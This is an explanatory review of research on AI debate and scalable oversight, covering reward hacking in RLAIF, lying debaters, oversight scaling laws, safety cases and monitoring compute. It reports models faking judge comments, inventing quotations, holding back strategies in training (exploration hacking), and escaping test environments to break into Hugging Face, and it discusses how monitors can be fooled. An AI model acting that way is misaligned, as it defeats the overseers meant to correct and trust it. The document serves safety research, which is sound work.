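Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this setup at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model learns from another model's verdicts. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

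Without a critic, the model soon learned to insert comments made to look as if the judge had written them. By 60% through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate over many training steps is more useful than one that peaks briefly.

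The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, but the limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain them. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but training taught them to attack those solutions anyway.

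They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic now bluffed by inventing quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy back to nearly that of the stronger judge with one objection. This is a rare case in which an extra round helped, and this result fits the theory better than the experiments with prompted debaters do, though both sides still used capital letters and accusations to win.

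Another test shows that a critic can identify correct solutions and still fail to convince the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

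According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. Wells and colleagues started with a model that had almost mastered its maths problems, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a stronger model, so both sides still had real room to improve.

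*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* replaced training with a method that needs less compute, generating up to 20 solutions and selecting the one most likely to win. This selection lowered accuracy when there was only a judge, but adding a critic removed the effect. The test covered just 10 programming questions.

Prover-verifier games are a related method in which the judge evaluates the output of a single AI. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained provers to write solutions that a small verifier model could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this training aims to make the reasoning easy to follow, which is not the same as making the conclusion true.

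### What model judges can show about people

Researchers use model judges mainly because they are cheaper than people. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from humans and more than 75,000 from models. With that many model decisions, they could vary the judge, its starting belief and the size of the panel, which would have cost too much with human judges.

Models are poor substitutes for human judges in testing whether a debate can teach a judge something new. A person who has never heard of a technology can learn a lot from two experts, but a model may already know the answer from its training data, in which case a debate can only confirm that answer or persuade the model to abandon it. This probably explains much of the conflict between the results of Carro and colleagues and earlier studies that found clear gains when the judge couldn't see the text.

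The judge's ability to check claims also matters. Debate theory assumes that the argument ends in something the judge can verify, but many of these experiments leave that step out. In the programming example, the judge could trace the counterexample and see the program fail, without trusting anyone. A judge who reads two 100-word accounts of aviation policy, with no sources to consult, can only decide which sounds more plausible.

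Model judges also have weaknesses that people may not share. A human marker is unlikely to be fooled by a sentence in an exam paper that says the marker has accepted the answer. People have other weaknesses, such as fatigue, and might be easier to impress with a fluent argument in a field they don't know. A model judge's failure therefore shows what a debater can learn to exploit, but not whether the same trick would work on a person.

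Debaters and judges from the same model family may understand each other unusually well, which would make debate look better than it is, or miss the same errors, which would make it look worse. All the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested have this problem, as does the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Both effects would be weaker if a person were judging an AI.

A developer might train each new model with verdicts from the previous one. In that case, the model judge isn't a stand-in, and experiments with model judges test the actual arrangement, although with a modest gap in strength. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* compared debate with three other oversight games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in strength, but the success rates of all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

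## Experiments in which the honest side is weaker or is given more time to think

In most debate experiments, including the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the two debaters are equally strong and only the judge is weaker. Few experiments make the honest debater the weaker one, and nobody seems to have trained a dishonest debater with far more compute than its honest opponent. The closest experiment is a 2024 tournament between unequal debaters. Its models are old, but it includes dozens of matches in which one side had a better model or more inference compute.

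### Making debaters more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge couldn't. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, over three rounds with at most 150 words per argument. A program checked each quotation against the story word for word and showed the judge whether it was genuine.

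The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them. In best-of-N, a debater writes N versions of an argument and another model picks the one most likely to convince the judge. In critique-and-refinement, a model writes several criticisms of a draft, and the debater revises the draft using the most helpful one. Both methods use inference compute to increase persuasiveness, so they show what a liar could do with compute it doesn't need for the task.

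The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer when the AIs arguing before them were GPT-4-Turbo models with 16 versions per argument:

| Method | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive. Persuasion helped in debate because debaters' skill at arguing for the correct answer improved faster than their skill at arguing for the wrong one.

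Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause of error was a weak argument from the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations. So the honest side's skill limited the judges' accuracy even when its opponent was no more skilled.

The benefit also depended on hiding the story from the judge. On general exam questions, which had no story to hide, Claude 2 did no better after reading debates between GPT-4 models than it did alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments.

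### How large a skill gap truth can make up for

For the tournament, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models, with different amounts of best-of-N and critique. In each match, two different debaters debated 291 questions and swapped sides, so each defended both the correct and the wrong answers. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

They turned the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two players have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

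$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A player 200 points ahead should win 76% of the time, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%.

Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for better debaters.

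Debates between copies of one model give an idea of its size. The copies are equally skilled, so any difference in how often they win comes from having the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo sided with the honest copy in 75.6% of these debates, which corresponds to an advantage of

$$400 \log_{10} \frac{0.756}{0.244} \approx 196 \text{ points}.$$

With human judges, who were right 88% of the time, the same formula gives about 346 points. An honest debater should therefore lose most debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo if its opponent is more than about 200 points better. That threshold is probably lower for weak debaters, since arguing for the right answer helps them less.

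The tournament results fit this estimate. The published win rates average over both sides, but they still limit how often the weaker debater can have won while defending the correct answer. If it won 18% of all its debates, it won at most 36% of the honest ones, even if it never won with a lie. The table shows four uneven matches:

| Weaker debater | Stronger debater | Weaker debater's win rate | Gap in points | Highest possible win rate when honest |
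|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 version | Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | 13.5% | 323 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 versions | GPT-4-Turbo, 4 versions and 8 critiques | 17.1% | 274 | 34% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 versions | GPT-4-Turbo, 32 versions | 18.1% | 262 | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 version | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 versions | 22.6% | 214 | 45% |

In the first three matches, the judge must have believed the stronger debater's lies in about two thirds of cases or more, even though the honest debater could read the whole story and show the judge genuine quotations.

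The last match is the closest to a pure compute gap, since both sides used the same model and one had 16 attempts at each argument. An honest debater with a single attempt probably lost more than half of its debates against a lying copy with 16. The 45% is uncertain by a few points, and it is also based on the unlikely assumption that the weaker copy never won while lying.

These results depend on the judge. GPT-4-Turbo both judged the debates and chose the best version of each argument, so the debater with 16 attempts was presenting the arguments its judge preferred. The single-attempt debater won 27.2% of the same debates overall when Claude 2.1 judged them and 35.7% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Those overall rates are too high to show that it lost most of the debates in which it was the honest side.

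A better judge would not necessarily protect a weak honest debater. Better judges gave more correct verdicts when the debaters were equally skilled, but differences in skill also had a larger effect on their verdicts.

The theorems in which a liar's extra compute doesn't matter rely on rules that specify exactly what the judge must check. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge had to form an impression of the whole debate, so the more skilful writer could win. Quotations were the only part checked mechanically. The judge's accuracy rose when debaters could use only quotations and fell when they could use only their own words.

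### Extra attempts instead of a better model

The tournament also shows how far a weaker model can catch up by using more inference compute. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each had one attempt, Claude won 42% of debates. With four versions and eight critiques, which took 16 model calls instead of one, Claude won 55% against a single-attempt GPT-4-Turbo. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges, also favored the debater with the extra calls, but only by about 52% to 48%.

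The same approach did not close a wider gap. With eight versions, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 38% of its debates against a single-attempt Claude 1.3, and with 16 it won 45%.

Generating more versions also soon stopped helping. GPT-4-Turbo debaters that chose among 8, 16 and 32 versions did almost equally well against one another. A debater can only choose among arguments it can write, so a hundred attempts may not produce the one that a better model would find. A liar who uses only this method faces the same limit, but a liar could also have a better model or train on the judge's verdicts.

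### Liars who give up

Developers train chatbots to be honest, which makes them bad at lying. Khan and colleagues found that debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded, especially on subjects such as mathematics, where false arguments are hard to write. They chose the QuALITY dataset partly because its long stories contain material for both sides, and they rewrote the debaters' instructions so that they would concede less often.

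The judge's accuracy is inflated when the dishonest debater concedes, so the measured advantage of truth may be larger than it would be against a model that has learned to lie well. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

The experiment also doesn't test the case in which the honest side has too little compute to do the task, because every debater could read the whole 7,000-token story.

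### Rating overseers against stronger systems

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, uses Elo ratings to measure another gap, between an overseer and the stronger system it oversees. Models played both roles in four games and received a separate rating for each role in each game.

They then compared these with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, as a proxy for general ability. If two models' ratings differ by 400 points, people should prefer the higher-rated model's answer ten times out of eleven.

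Engels and colleagues assume that as a model's general ability increases, its rating in a game stays flat until it can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once it plays perfectly. They checked this with a simple counting game in which the player who says 21 wins. The weakest models were all about equally bad, and the best ones stopped improving once they had found the winning strategy.

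From the fitted lines, they calculated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability, allowing for intermediate overseers where these help:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Playing as five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
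| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a deliberately hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping from the company that built it | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate did hardly better than chance. Debate looks far better than the other games because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who makes random moves almost never wins the others.

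The debate figure also doesn't measure how well debate works when the honest debater is weaker than the liar. Both debaters counted as the overseen system, so the judge always had help from an AI as strong as the liar.

The Backdoor Code result may be too pessimistic. In the games, even the strongest models did not clearly beat the weakest overseers more than half the time, and the 10% seems to come from extending the fitted lines to stronger systems. As models improved, they more often produced a hidden fault that worked, but the working faults of stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. A steep line for the overseen system is therefore due more to better programming than to better deception.

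In Wargames, stronger models were hardly better at escaping, while stronger overseers were better at stopping them. A third model decided what happened in the story, so the game may have tested which side wrote the more convincing plan. Engels and colleagues caution that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They also only instructed the models to deceive, and suggest that testing models trained to deceive would be more realistic.

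### Chains of overseers

Overseeing a much stronger model might be easier in steps. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then be trusted to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate when it helps.

In the simplest case, one point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let $\Delta$ be the total gap between the first overseer and the final system, and let $A$ be the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally able. A chain of $n$ steps works only if every step does, so its probability of success is

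$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

More steps make each one easier, because the gap at each step is only $\Delta/n$, but they also create more chances to fail. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger and the game favours the overseer by 400 points:

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
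| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. If the game favours neither side, adding intermediate steps only lowers the success rate. With a gap of 400 points, for example, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6%.

A chain therefore can't turn a bad oversight method into a good one, but it helps when overseers already have an advantage over systems of equal ability or improve faster than the systems they oversee. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers improved faster, so the best number of steps grew with the gap. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best only within a limited range of gaps.

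The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. In practice, one failure could cause others, since a deceptive model that passed its check would then check the next one. Winning a single game is also weak evidence that a model will oversee honestly.

Even a fairly reliable chain would be risky if developers had to repeat it. Engels and colleagues calculate this risk, assuming that any failure means a permanent loss of control. If developers repeated the chain once a year with a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after about six and a half years.

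### Groups that mix strong and weak models

Some experiments put stronger and weaker models in a group to discuss a question and then vote. Usually none of the models is trying to deceive the others, but the results show whether a model with the right answer can keep that answer through the discussion.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasoning and revised its own over two rounds. The table compares a majority vote before the discussion with one after it, on three sets of questions:

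| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Llama | 74.8% to 74.0% | 82.6% to 81.0% | 93.6% to 94.6% |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6% to 72.4% | 82.8% to 80.8% | 93.4% to 93.0% |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4% to 59.4% | 65.8% to 58.8% | 90.2% to 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% to 50.2% | 51.8% to 43.6% | 82.6% to 75.8% |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2% to 64.4% | 65.0% to 68.0% | 88.4% to 92.8% |

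Many of the differences are small compared with the margins of error, but groups with Mistral lost accuracy more often than they gained it. Two Llama models with one Mistral model did worse on all three sets after talking, even though Llama, the stronger model, was in the majority. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up a correct answer to agree with the others, so a wrong answer can spread without a skilled liar.

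Weak models also struggle to resist a group that is wrong. In logic puzzles from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a mistaken consensus in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. An honest but weak AI might therefore stop objecting when several stronger ones agree on a false answer, which would leave the judge without a critic.

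*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from groups of three models, one of which had received false information. The misinformed model started with the intended wrong answer in 30 to 64% of the debates. Models that disagreed with it switched to the false answer no more often than they would have switched to an ordinary dissenter's answer. Over several turns, the groups moved towards agreement without drifting towards the wrong answer.

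The misinformed model still did harm because its frequent disagreement gave the others more chances to change their minds. With one misinformed model in the group, debate did no better than a vote among models with the same exposure to the false information. Debate did better than the vote only when most of the models were misinformed. The experiment tests the effect of a false belief, but it doesn't test a stronger model that plans how to defend one.

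A model may be able to make a false answer beat a true one just by arguing confidently, which takes no extra compute. Wynn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one model stated a true answer calmly while another defended a false one with confidence and emotion. The model judge often chose the false answer and was very sure of it.

All these groups vote among themselves, whereas in a debate for oversight the honest AI has a fixed role and a reason to keep objecting. Wynn and colleagues point out that their models had no incentive to resist a persuasive mistake. A fixed role would stop an honest debater from changing sides without improving its arguments.

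### More time for the judge

An honest side that can't get a better model may still be able to give its current one more time to think. Khan and colleagues tested a simple version of this by having GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debate several times and taking the majority verdict. Using three verdicts raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, which removed about a fifth of the judge's errors. Using more than three didn't improve accuracy further. When the judge heard from a single consultant instead of a debate, repeated verdicts made it slightly less accurate.

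Longer debates did not help either, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate as a judge after the second round. An extra reply did help a weak judge when Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters, so additional rounds may be worth running only when debaters have learned to use them.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of thinking time more systematically. The researchers tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI models that reason privately before they answer. The model had to do a task, such as multiplying numbers or following a precise rule, while an attacker who controlled part of the input tried to make it give a wrong answer. The researchers varied both the attacker's effort and how much the model reasoned.

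When the task had one clearly correct answer, the attacker usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The model had no training against these attacks and no warning about them. In some cases the success rate rose before it fell, because a model that reasons only briefly may not understand what the attacker wants.

Extra reasoning was less reliable when the rules were vague. If it was debatable whether a request broke a policy, attackers could often find a wording that was not clearly forbidden, and their success rate didn't always fall when the model reasoned longer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more accurately with more time but can't use that time to fix a law with loopholes.

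That distinction matters for debate, where the protocol's designers can choose what the judge decides. Judging whether one step follows from another is a clear task, so more time should help, but it may not help a judge who has to decide which of two essays is more convincing. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since the attacker was trying to divert the model from its task, not argue for a false conclusion.

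Making models larger had not given the same protection. Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were only modestly and unreliably harder to mislead, and other work in which models with more pretraining compute did worse on some such tests. On clear-cut tasks, an overseer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from longer reasoning than from a bigger model.

Small models can also benefit from longer reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that freely available models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 became harder to mislead when they reasoned for longer, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When others could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A judge that thinks at length may therefore need to hide its reasoning from the debaters.

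According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), the benefit of extra reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues measured fades when attackers can see how each small change in the input would affect the model, or can use images as well as text. Extra reasoning still helped in those cases if the model was already fairly robust, and the more robust the model, the more it helped. Differences in model size did not explain this pattern.

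*Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that reasoning works by recombining what a model learned in training, so the model gains more from thinking about a misleading input the more the input's parts resemble its training data. If so, an overseer would gain least from extra time when a much stronger system presents arguments unlike any the overseer has seen. Training the overseer on such arguments could make the extra time more useful, but someone would have to produce them first.

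## Whether deployment should depend on how much compute oversight gets

Longer thinking can make an overseer harder to mislead, but the developer has to pay for it, and skimping may cause no visible harm for a long time. A rule could forbid developers from deploying a system until its oversight is strong enough. Compute is an attractive measure of strength because outsiders can count it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Outsiders would find it much harder to measure whether an overseer would notice a kind of lie that nobody has tried yet.

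### Oversight that grows with training

*High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown, 2025) presents an argument by Brown's colleague Stephen McAleer that alignment methods must scale with the compute used for reinforcement learning. Developers used to give a model a little alignment training after it had learned to predict text. McAleer argues that this won't work for models that have had long reinforcement learning, because they are more capable and pursue goals more persistently. Such a model might learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the alignment training. He also expects it to outsmart any small, trusted model that monitors it.

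McAleer would use tasks with known answers to train a monitor against a second model that searches for ways to fool it. Developers would then use the monitor throughout reinforcement learning and after deployment. For tasks without known answers, he suggests making debate part of the training. Brown points out that a monitor trained on tasks with known answers might be unreliable on other tasks.

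Brown disagreed with McAleer on two points. He thinks more reinforcement learning makes familiar problems worse but doesn't create a fundamentally different one. He also thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is easier than doing the task.

The evidence supports each position in different cases. A judge with very little compute can settle a dispute over one step of a written-out computation, however much compute the liar has. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, where the judge had to weigh whole arguments, weak honest debaters usually lost to much stronger liars. How much more compute the overseer needs therefore depends on what it has to check, and can't be determined from the system's training compute alone.

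### Four claims that a developer would have to defend

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and three colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and in about 12 hours it does one or two weeks of human work and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results.

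The developer trains the agent with prover-estimator debate and has to defend four claims:

| Claim | Where compute enters | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught both debaters to play about as well as they can | The estimator may need only a polynomial factor more compute than the prover, and training must find good strategies in a realistic time | A theorem that such strategies exist, and evidence that neither debater is holding back |
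| When both play that well, the answers are mostly correct | One debate replaces a complete tree of arguments that nobody could afford | A theorem that both give nearly the same answers, as well as stable arguments and good human judgement |
| The error rate stays low during use | Debate checks every action, and training continues | A bound on the losses while training continues |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Each finished paper goes through several debates | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

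Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers the part of the first claim that says good strategies exist, though the estimator can require an enormous amount of compute. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training will find these strategies, namely that players can solve simpler games of this type, whose strategies fit in a table, in polynomial time. They suspect debate training could take a lot of compute, because a model may need very large argument trees to justify what it has learned from many examples.

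The second claim depends on human judgement, but people can't judge a debate about every action, so a model has to predict their verdicts. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this model might deliberately misrepresent those verdicts, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety here, because they expect the protocol to give no answer when an argument is unstable.

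The third claim holds only if the stakes are low, which means that no small number of decisions can do much damage. Suppose one decision can cost at most $L$, the developer retrains the agent after every $k$ decisions, and the agent makes $T$ decisions in total. If it was wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of them at the end of its initial training, its total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of

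$$L k \sqrt{T} + L\, \varepsilon'\, T.$$

Suppose a single decision can lose at most 1,000 dollars, retraining happens after every 10 decisions, and the error rate is 0.1%. Ignoring constants, the first term of the bound is 10 million dollars over a million decisions, and the second is 1 million. Retraining a tenth as often would save compute but raise the first term to 100 million. If a single decision could lose a billion dollars, the bound would not be reassuring.

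For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour session and 1% of them are bad, or about 10 per session. That is too few if sabotage takes 50. But over 100 sessions the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent that could choose when to misbehave might put 50 of them into one session. The argument therefore works only if sessions can't coordinate with one another. Resetting the data centre between sessions helps, but copies of one model might make the same choice without communicating.

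A guarantee that holds for each question would help more than one that holds on average. Li and colleagues' protocol offers a guarantee for each question, and Buhl and colleagues designed their argument so that a developer could substitute a better protocol.

As an extra check, a version of the agent trained for this purpose debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, independently, it would pass five debates about once in 3,000 attempts. A correct paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five 77% of the time. The extra debates don't help if the paper exploits a mistake that the judge always makes.

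Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. The last two claims fail in a high-stakes setting. For that setting, the researchers suggest that an agent could generate many possible actions and debate them before taking one. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, and the compute needed would grow with the number of actions the agent considers.

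### A debater that holds back

The most serious gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. Suppose Bob knows an argument that would expose a certain type of faked experiment, but never uses it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, so Bob never learns to use the argument. Training then looks finished because the rewards have stopped improving.

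More training of the same kind may therefore achieve nothing. The developer could instead use the extra compute to test whether Bob is holding back. For example, a weaker, trusted model could write many replies to the same claim and pick the best. If that reply beats Bob's, he has probably been holding back. The test finds only what the trusted model can think of, so Bob could pass it and still be withholding arguments beyond that model's ability.

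Another test is to keep Alice's strategy fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. They also consider looking for signs of exploration hacking inside the model, and strongly expect that new methods of this kind will be necessary.

They see one advantage in this framing. A developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up much reward, without having to define or detect a hidden plan. Showing this is useful only if the reward is mostly right, so the advantage depends on the second claim.

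Even a debater that plays its best might mislead people over many answers. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau describes a model that gives a reasonable answer every time but consistently steers researchers away from one promising direction. Debating each answer more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the pattern. Pfau's team is looking for a training method that would make the model's choice among equally good answers look random.

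### What checking costs

The cost of a simple overseer is easy to work out. Suppose it costs a tenth as much per token as the system it checks and reads everything the system writes. Reading it all once adds 10% to the system's own cost, and reading it five times adds 50%. The table includes two other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Added to the system's cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer at a tenth of the cost reads everything once | 10% | 9% |
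| The same overseer reads everything five times | 50% | 33% |
| Overseer at the same cost reads everything once | 100% | 50% |
| Detector at a hundredth of the cost reads everything and passes 2% to an investigator at five times the cost | 11% | 10% |

The actual compute needed for oversight could be higher or lower. Reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one, but an overseer that reasons before giving its verdict also has to write tokens. It may have to read the files and web pages that the system used, too, which can be much longer than what the system wrote.

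The last arrangement uses about as much compute as the first and gives the suspicious cases a much stronger overseer. It works only if the low-compute detector flags the right cases, and a capable liar would try to look ordinary to it. Five readings by the same model may also be little better than three, since GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after three verdicts on the same debate.

Debate takes far more compute. In the three-level example of Li and colleagues' protocol, one debate takes 297 answers to subclaims, and reaching a 99% chance of catching a lie takes 293 debates, or about 87,000 answers. If each of these takes a hundredth as much compute as the original answer, the complete check takes 870 times as much compute as the original. With a compute budget equal to 20% of the system's, the developer could check one answer in about 4,350.

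A single debate would use about three times as much compute as the answer and catch a lie at least one time in 64. That might be enough to discourage lying during training, but holding a debate about every action in the safety case would roughly quadruple the total compute. Running the full number of debates makes sense only for rare and important decisions, so a rule based on average overhead would be a poor test of how well the developer checks those decisions.

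### What OpenAI spends on monitoring

OpenAI published a real figure in August 2026. In July, models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. The company also expanded its monitoring, which now uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, though this share varies a great deal between tasks.

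The monitoring resembles the last arrangement in the table. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to investigators that use much more. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. For comparison, with 20% of the system's compute, the overseer that uses a tenth as much compute as the system could read everything twice, and one that uses as much as the system could read a fifth of it.

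OpenAI's monitoring requirement depends on how capable the model is and what it is doing. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as a model called Sol use tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all tool use. The 20% is therefore the compute that the required monitoring happens to use, not a minimum that the monitors must receive.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages that follow the detectors: a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and attempts to defeat it. These tests are closer to a measure of adequate oversight than the amount of compute is, although they can include only attacks that somebody has recorded or invented.

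OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants shared safety standards enforced by auditors or governments. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly set the pace of AI progress. He thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own written reasoning and at thinking without writing anything down.

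The same article shows that restricting one model can shift compute to others. In the week after OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, compute allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the drop. This shift is not necessarily a failure if the other models are less dangerous, but a rule that covered only the newest model could leave a lot of activity with weaker oversight.

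The 20% overhead is also relevant to the objection that developers won't adopt oversight that uses a lot of compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for it. At least one leading developer was therefore willing to accept this overhead, although only after a serious incident. A competitor that uses less compute for oversight has more left for research and customers, which is an argument for a common requirement. Nobody has shown a similar willingness to run debates that use several times as much compute as the work they check.

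### Compute set aside for safety research

Some commitments reserve compute for safety research. This can improve future oversight methods, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks a system in use.

The best-known example is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. A new team called Superalignment was to lead the work. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to that amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. The company later said that it was still upholding the commitment.

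One of Kahn's sources said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of four years, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. So a developer could provide little compute in the early years without clearly breaking the promise. The 20% also referred to compute secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's total compute as that total grew.

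Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The article also says the company discussed reserving resources for safety as one option. A single week may not be typical, and the share depends on what counts as safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. It also proposes separately measuring how well people can oversee and stop the company's AI agents, which compute figures alone would not show.

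Outside researchers need compute too. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* reports that in October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years for AI safety research in Britain. The support will come as capacity from British cloud companies rather than as grants.

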